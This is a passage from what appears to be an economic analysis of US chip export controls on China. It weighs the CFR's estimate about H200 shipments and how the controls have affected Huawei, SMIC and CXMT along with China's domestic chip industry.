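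The controls' share of the gap is likely to grow. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That many chips would also have roughly doubled ChinaTalk's total. Beijing might not have allowed so many, since it was steering companies towards Huawei. It would probably have protected its own chipmakers to some degree whatever Washington did.

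Huawei's position without controls is harder to guess. Nvidia would have been a stronger competitor in China, but Huawei could have had TSMC make its Ascend processors openly and bought its memory from South Korea. It might now be selling more and better AI chips, all of them dependent on foreign factories. SMIC and CXMT would probably have had less reason to make advanced chips and fewer customers for them. The controls have left China with fewer good chips today but a larger advanced chip industry of its own, and the value of the current shortage depends on how quickly that industry improves.
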